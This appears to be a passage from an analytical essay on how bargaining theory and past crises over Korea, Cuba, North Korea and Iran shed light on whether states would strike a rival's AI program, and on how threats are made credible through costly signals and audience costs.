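War follows when the rising state's power grows by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war, which in the example means by more than 30 points. This is a simplified version of a condition that the political scientist Robert Powell derived for disputes that continue over time. Debs adds that, for a given increase in power, war is more likely if the rising state starts out weak, because attacking it is then more attractive. By that reasoning, a leading AI power might be quicker to strike a rival that was catching up than a trailing power would be to strike the leader. Mueller also considers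 a state that already has AGI and attacks others to keep its advantage.

Delaney applies the commitment problem to superintelligence. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and cooperation, which gives it some reason to keep its promises. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not become too dominant for anyone to punish in this way. Other countries would then depend entirely on its goodwill. Delaney stresses that they would not object to the superintelligence itself. If its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

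The argument depends on how much power AI would bring. If Fearon is right that even AGI would give its owner little leverage over a nuclear-armed rival, the developer's power might rise from 30 to only 40 or 50, and the threatener could safely wait. But a threatener that expected a rise to 65 would attack even if that estimate was too high.

A developer facing this problem learns little from studying the threatener's resolve. Even if the developer correctly concludes that the threatener hates the idea of war, the threatener may still attack because it expects the alternative to be worse.

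### Preventive war against a half-hidden program

The developer still decides whether to advance, and this can prevent war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that a large shift in power need not cause a war if the rival can see it coming, because a sensible state wouldn't begin a military build-up that the rival would certainly attack to stop. War can start when the rival sees only part of what is happening. The state then has some hope of finishing in secret, and the rival may attack because it suspects a build-up that doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

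Suppose the threatener can't see whether the developer has made the decisive advance. A strike now is worth 40 to it. Waiting is worth 35 if the developer has made the advance and 55 if it has held back. The threatener should strike if it thinks the advance is more than 75% likely. If it correctly puts the chance at 80%, it will strike, and one time in five it will hit a developer that had held back. Incomplete information is enough to cause this mistake, even when the threatener judges the odds correctly.

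In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model how one state's nuclear weapons program develops over time while a rival receives imperfect information about its progress. Attacking becomes attractive to the rival once it thinks the program is close to success. Because its information is imperfect, the rival may attack a program that is still far from a weapon or let another one finish.

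An AI program may be even harder to judge from outside than a nuclear one. A developer that pushes ahead to test a threat also makes the threatener think the program is closer to success. This may provoke the threatener to attack when it had been willing to wait.

### A closing window for attack

A test is more dangerous when a strike would work better now than later, perhaps because the developer is hardening its program. This is true even if the threatener is no more resolved than before.

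The threatener in the running example tolerates a program of up to 60 only if it could strike just as well later. Suppose instead that a strike next year would have only a 40% chance of success. That strike would be worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the threatener, so the developer could then run a program of 80 without provoking a strike.

If this year and all later years count equally, the threatener can expect 10 points from the later period (half of 20). It needs 30 more from this year to match the 40 it would get by striking now. Since this year also counts for half, it has to keep 60 of this year's 100 points, so it will tolerate a program no larger than 40. If a later strike had only a 20% chance of success, the limit would fall to 20.

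Even if years of experience had taught a developer that a program of 55 was safe, the same program would now provoke a strike. If the later years counted for three quarters of the total and a later strike had only a 20% chance of succeeding, even a complete halt this year would not prevent a strike now. The threatener would get 25 points from the halt and could expect nothing in later years, while a strike would give it 40.

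Officials also have less time to check a report when their chance to strike is running out. If they think they can strike just as well next month, they can ask analysts to look again, as they did with the Chinese ship. If they think tonight is their last chance, they may act on a report they only half believe.

In separate chapters of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous. He warns that a state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel an "imperative to strike first".

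The calculation above supports Brundage's view on speed. The faster the developer advances, the more value a strike loses between decisions, and the less the threatener will tolerate today. Openness could still prevent attacks over advances that never happened, but Delaney warns that it could also backfire, because a threatener with a clear view of the program might discover that the developer was closer to success than it had feared.

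## Four crises in which a doubted threat was tested

Governments have tested doubted threats before, though never over an AI program. Political scientists call the state that defies a threat the *challenger*. The challenger in each of the four crises below corresponds to the AI developer. The United States has been both the challenger and the state making the threat.

| Crisis | Threatener | Challenger | What the threatener wanted to prevent | What followed |
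|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | China | United States | American troops in North Korea | War |
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Nuclear missiles in Cuba | A blockade, then a settlement |
| North Korea, 1993–2006 | United States | North Korea | A North Korean bomb | A nuclear test and no attack |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | United States and Israel | Iran | An Iranian bomb | Two attacks, the second leading to a regional war |

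### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations (UN) force to the South's defense. In mid-September that force landed at Inchon, behind the invaders, and turned the war in the South's favor. Washington then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the prewar border, or advance north and unify Korea by force.

At 1 a.m. on October 3, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, urgently contacted the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, to say that China would send troops if UN forces crossed the parallel. China and the United States had no reliable direct channel, so Zhou sent the warning through India. Webb (1950), in *Circular telegram*, passed it on to American embassies two days later, adding that China would stay out if only South Koreans crossed. The historian Donggil Kim (2018), in *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited*,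 found no such exception in any Chinese document, so the message may have changed on the way.

Most American officials doubted the threat. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007), a study of their private papers, describes several recurring reasons. They distrusted Panikkar. They thought Moscow made China's decisions, and Moscow was keeping out of the war. They also thought China had missed its best chance to intervene, in August, when the UN force held only a corner of the peninsula. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, considered a Chinese attack "sheer madness".

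Kim writes that in early September they saw Chinese troops gathering at the border and feared an intervention. When China did not intervene, they grew more confident that it would stay out.

A few officials disagreed. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs considered it unsafe to treat Zhou's warning as a bluff. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on Northeast Asia, thought the warning was probably mostly a bluff but proposed sending only South Korean troops north, which would have avoided testing it.

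Ovodenko finds that even the doubters, including President Truman, became more worried as the warnings accumulated, but they still went ahead. Truman had authorized the crossing on September 27, six days before Zhou spoke to Panikkar, and Acheson argued that plans were already in motion and that hesitating would be riskier than advancing. A challenger that thinks it would lose a lot by stopping will accept a higher chance of war, as in the simple yes-or-no calculation. The Americans could therefore have taken the warning more seriously each week and still not have been worried enough to stop.

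On October 15, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN force, told Truman that China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu River, the border with Korea, and that they would be "slaughtered". Within four days the Chinese began to cross. Ovodenko puts their force at more than 300,000.

China's leaders wavered over whether to intervene, according to Kim's account, which draws on Chinese and Russian records, so the Americans did not simply misread a firm resolve. On the night of October 2, hours before Zhou warned Panikkar, Mao Zedong told Stalin through the Soviet ambassador that China had better not send troops for now. On October 5 the Chinese leadership decided to send them if the Soviet Union helped. Stalin then refused to provide prompt air cover, and on October 12 Mao twice agreed to stay out. The next day the leadership decided again to send troops.

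Kim attributes this last reversal to Peng Dehuai, who was to command the Chinese troops. Peng argued that the Americans would halt near a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan once Chinese troops appeared. China could then hold the far north without fighting and spend six months training with Soviet weapons. Peng had some grounds for expecting the Americans to halt. MacArthur had told his non-Korean troops to stay south of a set line, and on October 10 China had received a British assurance that only Korean troops would be stationed near its border. These measures were meant to keep China out of the war, but if Kim is right, they made entering it look less dangerous. MacArthur moved the line north on October 17 and abolished it a week later.

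Other historians interpret the same weeks differently. Shen Zhihua thinks Mao was stalling Stalin while winning over his own colleagues and seeking better terms. Chen Jian and William Stueck argue that Zhou's warning was meant to buy time for final preparations and to justify a war that China already intended to fight. Kim has good evidence for what Mao told Moscow, since Stalin promptly informed the North Koreans that China had refused, but Mao's private intentions are harder to establish.

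The disagreement matters because bargaining models assume that a threatener knows its own type, and on Kim's account China did not. An American spy who read Mao's messages on October 12 would have correctly reported that China was staying out, but the report would have been out of date a day later.

### Cuba, 1962

In spring 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, a Soviet ally 90 miles from the United States. The first 40 launchers would have raised the number of American targets that Soviet missiles could hit by more than half, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), a secret reconstruction of Khrushchev's thinking.

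President Kennedy publicly warned against such a deployment on September 4 and more strongly on September 13. By then the plan was months old, and equipment for the launch sites had probably arrived. Kennedy also had domestic political reasons to issue the warnings. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) describes how Republican senators had accused him of hiding a Soviet missile base from the public. Soviet officials could have taken his statements for domestic politics.

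Khrushchev had other reasons for doubt. The CIA analysts list Kennedy's refusal to rescue the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, his acceptance of the Berlin Wall and his reluctance to intervene in Laos. Kennedy's earlier warnings had also been general. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the United States had put its own missiles in Turkey and Italy without much protest from Moscow. The analysts also point out that Khrushchev could explore American intentions while installing the missiles, because he could still remove them. They therefore doubt that even an early and specific warning would have stopped him.

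In their view, the September warnings did change Khrushchev's mind about Kennedy. After the first he saw a good chance that the United States would resist, and after the second he thought it probable. But he expected nothing worse than a blockade followed by negotiations, so he lied about the missiles and pressed on. Nearly all the medium-range missiles reached Cuba after September 13. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, from JFK: The Last Speech, he had already ordered faster deliveries on September 5, when he learned that the Americans had found his anti-aircraft missiles. A challenger that begins to believe a threat may speed up instead of stopping, hoping to finish before the other side acts.

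The CIA analysts had to infer all this from public statements and Soviet behavior. They thought Khrushchev almost certainly realized by mid-October that the Americans had found the missiles or soon would. But his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy on October 18. The Cold War International History Project's *Foreign Ministry Documents* shows that Gromyko's report home the next day contained no hint of the discovery.

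The notes in the Cold War International History Project's *Session of 22 23 Oct 1962* (2022) fit the analysts' account better. As Soviet leaders waited for Kennedy to speak on October 22, they thought he might announce a blockade or do nothing. They also feared an invasion of Cuba and discussed using short-range nuclear weapons against an American airborne landing.

Historians still disagree about what Khrushchev was trying to do. The CIA analysts thought he mainly wanted to improve the balance of power, and that he knew he couldn't hide the larger sites from American aircraft. Radchenko and Zubok, drawing on Soviet records declassified much later, say in *Blundering on the brink* that he feared an American invasion of Cuba and resented American assertiveness in Europe. They also say he believed the operation would stay secret, because a general had told him palm trees would conceal the missiles.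 Officers who surveyed the sites found the trees far too sparse, but the news apparently never reached him.

If Radchenko and Zubok are right, Khrushchev was counting more on Kennedy not knowing about the missiles than on Kennedy being weak. He meant to present a fait accompli, and a warning about what Kennedy would do if he found missiles had little force while Khrushchev expected him not to find any in time. Khrushchev could also have doubted Kennedy's resolve. Serhii Plokhy's view in *Nuclear Folly* is that Khrushchev thought he could bully the young president (Library Journal review). Khrushchev's colleague Anastas Mikoyan disagreed with the plan's assumptions, telling him that the Americans would find the launchers and bomb them, probably killing Soviet soldiers (HistoryNet).

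Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and massed forces for an invasion, which made his threat believable. Khrushchev turned his military cargo ships around on October 23 and agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles. The analysts credited Kennedy's readiness to use force and wrote that he had given no substantial concessions. But in return for the missiles' removal, Kennedy had publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey.

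### North Korea, 1993–2006

North Korea defied American threats for 13 years and got its bomb. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In November President Clinton said North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. In June 1994, after North Korea had unloaded fuel containing plutonium from its reactor at Yongbyon, the Pentagon prepared plans to bomb the site. There was doubt that the United States would attack, because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul in return, but nobody doubted that American aircraft could destroy the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and by October the two governments had agreed to freeze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

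The agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then moved ahead one step at a time. It expelled inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month, restarted the reactor, extracted more plutonium, declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one on October 9, 2006. American officials repeatedly said that they would not tolerate this, but responded with sanctions and talks.

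North Korea tested the threat and succeeded, but that does not prove the threat was always empty. Clinton's officials made serious preparations in 1994, and a deal removed the reason to act on them. The United States may have been resolved to carry out its threat then but distracted by 2003, when it was fighting in Iraq.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Iran's case is the most recent, and uranium enrichment, like AI, has both civilian and military uses. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5%, a bomb needs about 90%, and by 2025 Iran was enriching to 60%. In March of that year President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, giving him two months to reach a new agreement and threatening military action if there was none.

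Five rounds of talks followed in Oman and Rome. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, Iran offered to reduce enrichment to 3.67% and send its stockpile to another country, and complained that Trump's messages contradicted one another. The United States eventually demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

*Compellence* is the use of threats or force to make a state change what it is already doing, whereas deterrence is meant to keep it from starting. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* describes Trump's policy as compellence, so Iran could test his threat just by refusing to give anything up, whereas the Americans in Korea had to cross a line to test China's. A developer threatened with a strike unless it shut down an existing AI program could likewise defy the threat by continuing to run the program.

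#### What Tehran believed before June 2025

Iran had reasons to doubt the threat. Doran, in *Ultimate Deception*, thinks Khamenei's confusion is easy to understand. Trump had said he would hold Iran responsible for all attacks by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran supports, but he did not. Israel also seemed to be on its own, because Trump had made his own deal with the Houthis while they were still attacking Israel and had skipped the country when he toured the Gulf.

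The Washington Examiner's *The Iran war started under Biden, not Trump* goes back further, to April 2024, when Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel despite an American warning and, in the article's view, faced no consequences. Both articles infer Tehran's beliefs from Washington's actions. They do not show that Khamenei reasoned this way, and the 2024 warning came from a different president.

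The available evidence suggests that Iran made a more specific mistake, misjudging the timing and targets of an attack. Iranian officials thought Israel would wait until after a sixth round of talks, due in Muscat in mid-June. Their military planners expected any attack to concentrate on nuclear sites and spare Tehran. Israel struck on June 13, just after Trump's deadline passed, and hit the capital as well. On June 22 American bombers attacked three nuclear sites, and the fighting stopped two days later.

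Tehran had therefore planned for an attack rather than dismissing the threat as a bluff, but it misjudged when the attack would come and how far it would go. The remaining talks may have given it false comfort, because it apparently assumed that nobody would strike while a meeting was still scheduled.

#### What Tehran believed before February 2026

The June attack showed that the United States would use force. Safaei (2026), writing five days before the second attack, argued that the June attack had made every later American threat credible, and that the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January had added to that credibility. But he thought Iran's exchange with the United States had been brief enough to suggest to Iran that Washington was readier to start a fight than to continue one.

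In terms of the earlier yes-or-no choice, Iran would have raised its estimate of the chance of a strike and lowered its estimate of the damage. Suppose Iran would gain 10 points by holding firm if no attack came. If it expected to lose 10 points in an attack, it would hold firm as long as it put the chance of one below 50%. If it expected to lose 90, it would hold firm only if it put the chance below 10%. A government that put the chance at 40% would hold firm in the first case and give way in the second. A government that believes a threat may therefore still hold firm if it expects only a short strike, even when the threatener is willing to start a war.

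The Middle East Institute's *Iran Considers Its Response to Potential Renewed US-Israeli Strikes* gives a different account of Tehran's thinking. It says Iran's leaders thought their regime's survival was at stake. They did not believe they could deter a strike, but hoped to make continued fighting so damaging that the United States would hesitate to escalate. They expected a terrible war, yet had little reason to give way if they thought concessions would also endanger the regime.

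So two nearly opposite beliefs about the damage could have led to the same refusal. Both accounts come from outside analysts, and some people in Tehran may well have held one belief while others held the other. In both accounts, Iran's leaders took the danger of an attack seriously by early 2026.

It is less clear that Iran expected to be attacked whatever it did. Moinian (2026) notes in *Washington's Four Wrong Assumptions About the Iran War* that the regime had scaled back its ambitions and made nuclear compromises under existential threat before, although ideology drives it as well as calculation. It also kept negotiating, meeting American officials on February 17 and again in Geneva on February 26. USC Dornsife describes Iran as more open on removing its enriched uranium than on other issues, and not open at all on its ballistic missiles. A government certain of attack might still negotiate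 to gain time, but it would have little reason to discuss giving up its most valuable bargaining chip.

It is also unclear whether a better offer would have prevented the war. The Jerusalem Post reported that the turning point came on the evening of February 26, and rejected later claims that Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had settled on an attack weeks earlier. The Geneva meeting mattered if the newspaper is right, but if the later claims are right, Iran was negotiating after Trump and Netanyahu had already decided to attack.

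On February 27, with a fourth round of talks due in Geneva the following week, Trump said that he was "not happy" with Iran's approach but that there would be more talks. Hours later the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed much of its political and military leadership, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It was the second time in less than nine months that Iran had been attacked while another round of talks was scheduled.

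The evidence best supports the view that Tehran treated neither threat as a pure bluff. In 2025 it thought it had more time. In 2026 it thought an attack was likely but would not make the concessions that might have averted it. It may also have underestimated how far the attackers would go. Iranian records could change this account, as Soviet and Chinese records did for Cuba and Korea.

#### What the threateners misjudged

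The attackers made a similar mistake. Some observers took Iran's restraint in earlier clashes for hesitation or a lack of capability. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues instead that Iran deliberately held back its stronger options while it studied Israeli and American missile defenses. In 2026 it used those options, choosing targets such as ports and energy facilities in the Gulf for their economic and political effect. This interpretation relies partly on hindsight, since fear could have produced the same restraint in 2025. But Iran clearly could do more than it had done in the earlier clashes.

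The short war of June 2025 thus gave each side a reason to think the other would not fight for long. It may have made both sides more confident but less accurate in judging each other's resolve, even though a limited strike is supposed to reduce uncertainty about resolve.

The attacks did not end the nuclear dispute either. By early May 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *How Trump Got Iran Wrong*, Trump was considering a raid to seize highly enriched uranium from under the rubble of Iran's nuclear sites. The raid would probably have required thousands of troops on the ground, under attack, for up to a week.

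### Why crises are a biased sample

In three of these four crises, the challenger went ahead despite a warning and met with force or a blockade. In the other, it got what it wanted. A threat that works well may leave no crisis for historians to study, because the rival never starts the forbidden project. These four cases therefore don't show that threats usually fail.

Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, shows that this problem can reverse the apparent effect of a credible threat. Before a crisis, a challenger uses public evidence, such as alliances and armies, to estimate how likely the threatener is to fight. If the threatener looks resolved, only highly motivated challengers go ahead. They have already taken that resolve into account, so a further warning is unlikely to stop them.

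Suppose there are 100 possible challengers, of which 20 are determined and 80 are opportunists who will stop if they meet firm resistance. If the threatener looks weak, all 100 start a challenge. When it then issues a firm warning, the 80 opportunists back down and the other 20 go ahead, so its warnings appear to work 80% of the time. If the threatener looks strong, the opportunists never try, and only the determined 20 start a challenge. None of them backs down. A historian who counted only crises would find that the strong-looking threatener's warnings always failed, even though looking strong had prevented 80 challenges.

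Fearon tested this reasoning on 58 crises since 1885, which Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In each, one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the victim. Huth and Russett had found that once a crisis began, the protector's warnings were less likely to work if the victim was its ally, as Fearon's argument predicts. An alliance ought to make protection more credible, and it probably discourages many challenges before they become crises.

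Military strength has a different effect, because a challenger tends to confront a strong state over an issue that state may not care about. The challenger is only probing and often retreats when it meets resistance. Fearon lists 19 crises in which the protector had an unusually large advantage in troops it could mobilize, and its warning worked in 16 of them. China's warning over North Korea in 1950 is one of the three failures. Fearon concludes that the data fit his hypotheses quite well, apart from one variable with an unexpected effect.

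He also expects warnings to work less well between states that have already been through a crisis together. Each has shown that it cares enough to run risks, so a state that begins a second challenge probably expects resistance. Iran in February 2026 is an example. Its leaders had already lived through one attack, and those who still refused American terms were unlikely to give in to another threat.

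The Korean case fits too, since American officials could see that China would dislike having their army on its border and had considered the danger for weeks before Zhou's warning. In the Cuban crisis, Kennedy's words in September did not stop Khrushchev, but a blockade and an assembling invasion force still worked in October because Khrushchev learned something from them that he had not already allowed for.

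The same bias would affect evidence about AI. If most governments held back because of sabotage threats, outsiders would see ordinary, cautious programs and might conclude that the threats had no effect. A government that pushed ahead openly would probably have already considered the danger and accepted it.

### How an AI program differs from these cases

The states making threats in these crises could see much of what they were trying to stop. China could follow UN forces moving up the Korean peninsula, and American aircraft photographed launch sites in Cuba. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, specialized installations, and inspectors visited them for years. Satellites can find a data center just as easily, but they cannot show what it is computing.

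The limits in these crises were also clearer than they are for AI. The 38th parallel was a line on a map, and a missile was either in Cuba or not. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment to a fraction of a percent, and everyone knows roughly what a bomb requires. Even so, the challengers misjudged what would happen when they crossed these limits or refused to retreat from them. AI has no limit this clear, so a developer might cross one without knowing it.

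Iran and North Korea were also much weaker than the United States. Neither could have answered an attack with nuclear strikes on American cities, as China could. Past strikes on Iran are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone would strike a great power's AI program.

Cuba is closer in this respect, since both sides had nuclear weapons. But Kennedy could use a blockade as a step between words and bombing. It was visible, stopped further deliveries, and gave Khrushchev several days to reconsider before any shooting began. The nearest equivalent against an AI program already running inside the developer's own borders might be a cyberattack, which would be much harder to recognize as a warning.

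## Why a warning must be costly to be believed

China's warning of October 1950 came true within weeks, yet most American officials had doubted it. A threatener prepared to attack wants the developer to believe its warnings, and the developer wants to know whether an attack will come, so both should gain from an honest conversation. But a bluffer can use the same words. Theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker faces no penalty for making it or going back on it, and they disagree about how much of it a rival should ignore.

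### Why a bare announcement changes nothing

Fearon studied cheap talk by adding a step to his 1995 model. In this step, the threatener can say anything about what it would fight over before the developer chooses the size of its program. He found that the developer chooses the same size whatever the threatener says, and the risk of war stays the same.

In the earlier worked example, program sizes range from 0 to 1 and the developer's best choice is 0.65. Suppose a stern warning would persuade it to stay at 0.5, while anything milder would leave it at 0.65. Every threatener prefers the smaller program, so every threatener gives the stern warning, including those that would tolerate 0.65. The developer therefore learns nothing from the warning, so it still chooses 0.65 and faces the same 37.5% risk of war.

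Fearon noted some limits of the result. His proof assumes that the developer does not choose between programs at random. He suspected that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it. The result also allows announcements to change the developer's beliefs, as long as they do not change what it does. The model covers a single encounter, whereas states that expect many similar disputes may want to protect their reputations.

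A threatener may also have reasons to hide its resolve, perhaps to keep the advantage of surprise or to avoid looking like the aggressor. Fearon uses the example of July 1914, when Germany backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would give it whether or not it meant to fight. On July 18 the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

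Germany could have asked Britain directly what it would do. But the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was concealing how strongly he supported Austria, and asking might have revealed this. Fearon thinks the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, when Austria and Germany could no longer easily back down.

### When costless words can inform

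The political scientist Anne Sartori argues that the need to protect a reputation can make words believable. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) retells her example of President Johnson, who in 1968 distinguished between American interests in Berlin and in Czechoslovakia. If Johnson had falsely threatened to fight over Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union might have exposed the bluff and then doubted his commitment to Berlin.

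Suppose a successful bluff gains a threatener 3 points, and getting caught loses it 10 points in later disputes. If the developer tests 30% of threats, a bluff on average gains 2.1 points (70% of 3) and loses 3 (30% of 10), so the threatener does better to be honest. This argument depends on the threatener expecting later disputes in which its credibility will matter. A government that thinks a rival's AI will soon end its independence has little reason to protect its reputation.

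Trager offers a different reason to believe words alone, one that holds even if neither side cares about its reputation. States usually have several quarrels at once, and a state making a threat can make one demand more believable by giving up another. In Vienna in 1961, President Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos," to convince him that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin.

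Trager's numerical example fits a threatener that objects to both a developer's AI program and another issue, such as a military base near its border. For each side, war is worth 20 and peace with everything it wants is worth 50. Losing on an issue lowers the threatener's payoff by 35 if the issue is important to it and by 5 if not. For the developer, the losses are 15 and 5, respectively. Each side knows which issues are important to it and thinks there is a 60% chance that any given issue is important to its rival.

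The threatener will fight if it loses on an important issue, but would rather lose on two minor ones than fight. It can announce that it will fight over the program, the base, or both.

- If it names only one issue, the developer concedes that issue and keeps the other.
- If it names both, the developer concedes both unless both are important to the developer, in which case it concedes neither. The chance that it concedes is 64%.

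A threatener that cares only about the program has a reason to say so. Admitting it gets the threatener 45, while claiming to care about both issues would get it only about 39 on average, because that claim brings a 64% chance of getting everything and a 36% chance of war. A threatener that cares about neither issue does lie. It would not fight if the developer refused, so claiming to care about both gets it about 46, compared with 45 for naming only one.

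The developer knows that a threatener who names only one issue is honest. A threatener who names both may be bluffing, but the announcement raises the developer's estimate of the chance that it would really fight over either issue from 36% to 69%. Without any announcement, the developer would concede both issues only 16% of the time.

A threatener can use this method only if it has something plausible to give up. If the developer already knows that the threatener cares little about the base, a promise not to fight over it is worthless. Trager also cites James Morrow's argument that linking issues may make a state look weak.

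Making the threat in private may help too. Trager summarizes work by Shuhei Kurizaki, who argues that states sometimes threaten in private to avoid arousing the public in the threatened state. A government can presumably yield more easily if its citizens won't find out.

### Paying in advance

A threatener can also do something that a bluffing state would find too costly to imitate. Fearon's 1995 article lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would hurt a leader at home if they proved false. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divides such *costly signals* into *sunk-cost signals*, whose cost the threatener bears in advance whatever happens next, and *hand-tying signals*, whose cost it bears only if it backs down.

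Suppose a strike would certainly stop a program but would take 8 points from the threatener. Stopping the program is worth 3 points to a bluffing threatener and 12 to a resolved one. If the developer continues, the bluffing threatener would lose 5 by striking, so it does nothing and gets 0. The resolved one strikes and gains 4.

Suppose the threatener can spend money publicly before the developer decides. The developer will stop if it sees the spending and continue otherwise.

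- The bluffing threatener would gain 3 if the developer stopped, so it will not spend more than 3.
- The resolved threatener would gain 12 if the developer stopped. If it spent nothing, it would have to strike and would gain 4. It is therefore willing to spend up to 8.

Any price between 3 and 8 separates a resolved threatener from a bluffing one. At a price of 5, a bluffing threatener would lose 2 by signaling, while a resolved one would get 7, more than the 4 it would get by striking. The developer can safely believe the signal even if the money bought nothing useful. A resolved threatener would choose a price just above 3, since anything more is wasted.

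The method works less well if there are many types of threatener. Suppose stopping the program could be worth any amount from 0 to 12 to a threatener. One that valued it at 7.9 would never strike, because a strike costs 8, but it would accept a cost of almost 7.9 to make the developer stop. The signal would have to cost as much as a strike to keep out every bluffer. The developer would avoid an attack, but a resolved threatener would do no better than by striking.

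Some countries may be too rich to prove their resolve by spending money. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, quotes Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, who called it absurd to think that the United States had unbalanced its budget by spending $2 billion on nuclear forces it had decided never to use. Slantchev replies that such spending is informative only if it is large compared with a country's wealth.

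### Making it costly to back down

A leader can commit himself to a threat by making it in public, because his own citizens will then punish him if he does not carry it out. Political scientists call this punishment *audience costs*.

In the example, the bluffing threatener would lose 5 by striking, so any larger penalty for backing down, such as 6, would make it strike when the developer tests it. A hand-tying signal creates such a penalty and can therefore turn a bluff into a real threat. The threatener loses nothing by sending the signal if the developer gives way.

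The danger is that some developers will not give way. Suppose 20% of developers want the program so much that they would push ahead even if they were certain of a strike, while the other 80% would stop if they thought a strike was at least 50% likely. Suppose also that 30% of threateners are resolved and 70% are bluffing at the start. The threatener can send no signal, incur a sunk cost of 3, or accept a penalty of 6 for backing down.

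| Signal | Resolved threatener's average gain | Bluffing threatener's average gain | Average for all threateners | Risk of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Sunk cost of 3 | 7.4 | 0 | 2.2 | 6% |
| Penalty of 6 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 20% |

Without a signal, every developer pushes ahead, and the resolved threateners, who make up 30% of all threateners, strike. If a signal requires a sunk cost of 3, only resolved threateners send it, and they strike only the 20% of developers that defy them. With the penalty, resolved and unresolved threateners both make the threat, because they expect most developers to stop. Both must then strike the 20% that don't, though the unresolved threateners would otherwise have done nothing.

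The threatener does best by tying its hands, but this makes a strike more than three times as likely as a sunk cost does. In Fearon's 1997 models, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war.

His other main result is that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. In the solutions to his models, any leader who pays for a signal, or accepts a penalty for backing down, responds if challenged. A weak signal can do more harm than good, because the rival may conclude that the leader lacked the resolve to send a stronger one.

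Real leaders sometimes draw red lines and then let a rival cross them. Fearon acknowledges that this is a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models seems plausible. One possible explanation is that a leader can often find an excuse for backing down, so the penalty is smaller than it first appeared.

A resolved threatener may also decide that no signal is worth sending. In the example, a sunk cost of 3 is worthwhile only if more than 37.5% of developers would stop. If only 20% would, a resolved threatener gets 2.6 from signaling and 4 from simply striking. The Yale political scientist Noam Reich goes further in *Dynamic Screening*, predicting that resolved states will not bother with sunk costs or audience costs, so a rival will take an investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If he is right, the signals that Fearon's models recommend could encourage a developer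 to push ahead.

### Preparing to carry out the threat

Most military signals also change how a war would go. Slantchev argues that mobilizing forces both sinks costs and ties hands. The threatener pays for the mobilization whatever happens, and because mobilizing makes it more likely to win, fighting becomes more attractive compared with backing down. It can therefore commit itself to fight without making any promise to its citizens.

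Suppose stopping a program is worth 12 to a threatener, a strike costs 8, and the strike has a 60% chance of success. Striking is worth 7.2 − 8 = −0.8, so the threatener would not strike. If it then spends 2 on preparations that raise the chance of success to 80%, striking is worth 9.6 − 8 = 1.6, and it would carry out the threat. If the preparations raised the chance to only 65%, a strike would still lose 0.2, so the preparations would be a bluff. Some states do bluff in the published version of Slantchev's model (2005), unlike in Fearon's models.

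With the same numbers, preparing to strike can leave a state worse off. The threatener spends 2 on preparations in the hope that the developer will stop. If the developer pushes ahead, the threatener strikes, because striking gains it 1.6. But it has already spent the 2, so it ends up 0.4 worse off than if it had never prepared.

Slantchev describes this as a two-step route to war. States first prepare while unsure of each other's resolve. They may then find that both have prepared enough to be willing to fight but not enough to make the other give way. They may go to war even if they know each other's resolve perfectly well by then. Slantchev illustrates this with China's entry into the Korean War.

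In his model, war is most likely when the threatener cares a moderate amount. A threatener that cares little does not mobilize, and there is no war. One that cares more mobilizes and attacks, while one that cares most mobilizes on such a scale that its rival gives way. The threatener most likely to attack a developer is therefore not necessarily the one with the most at stake.

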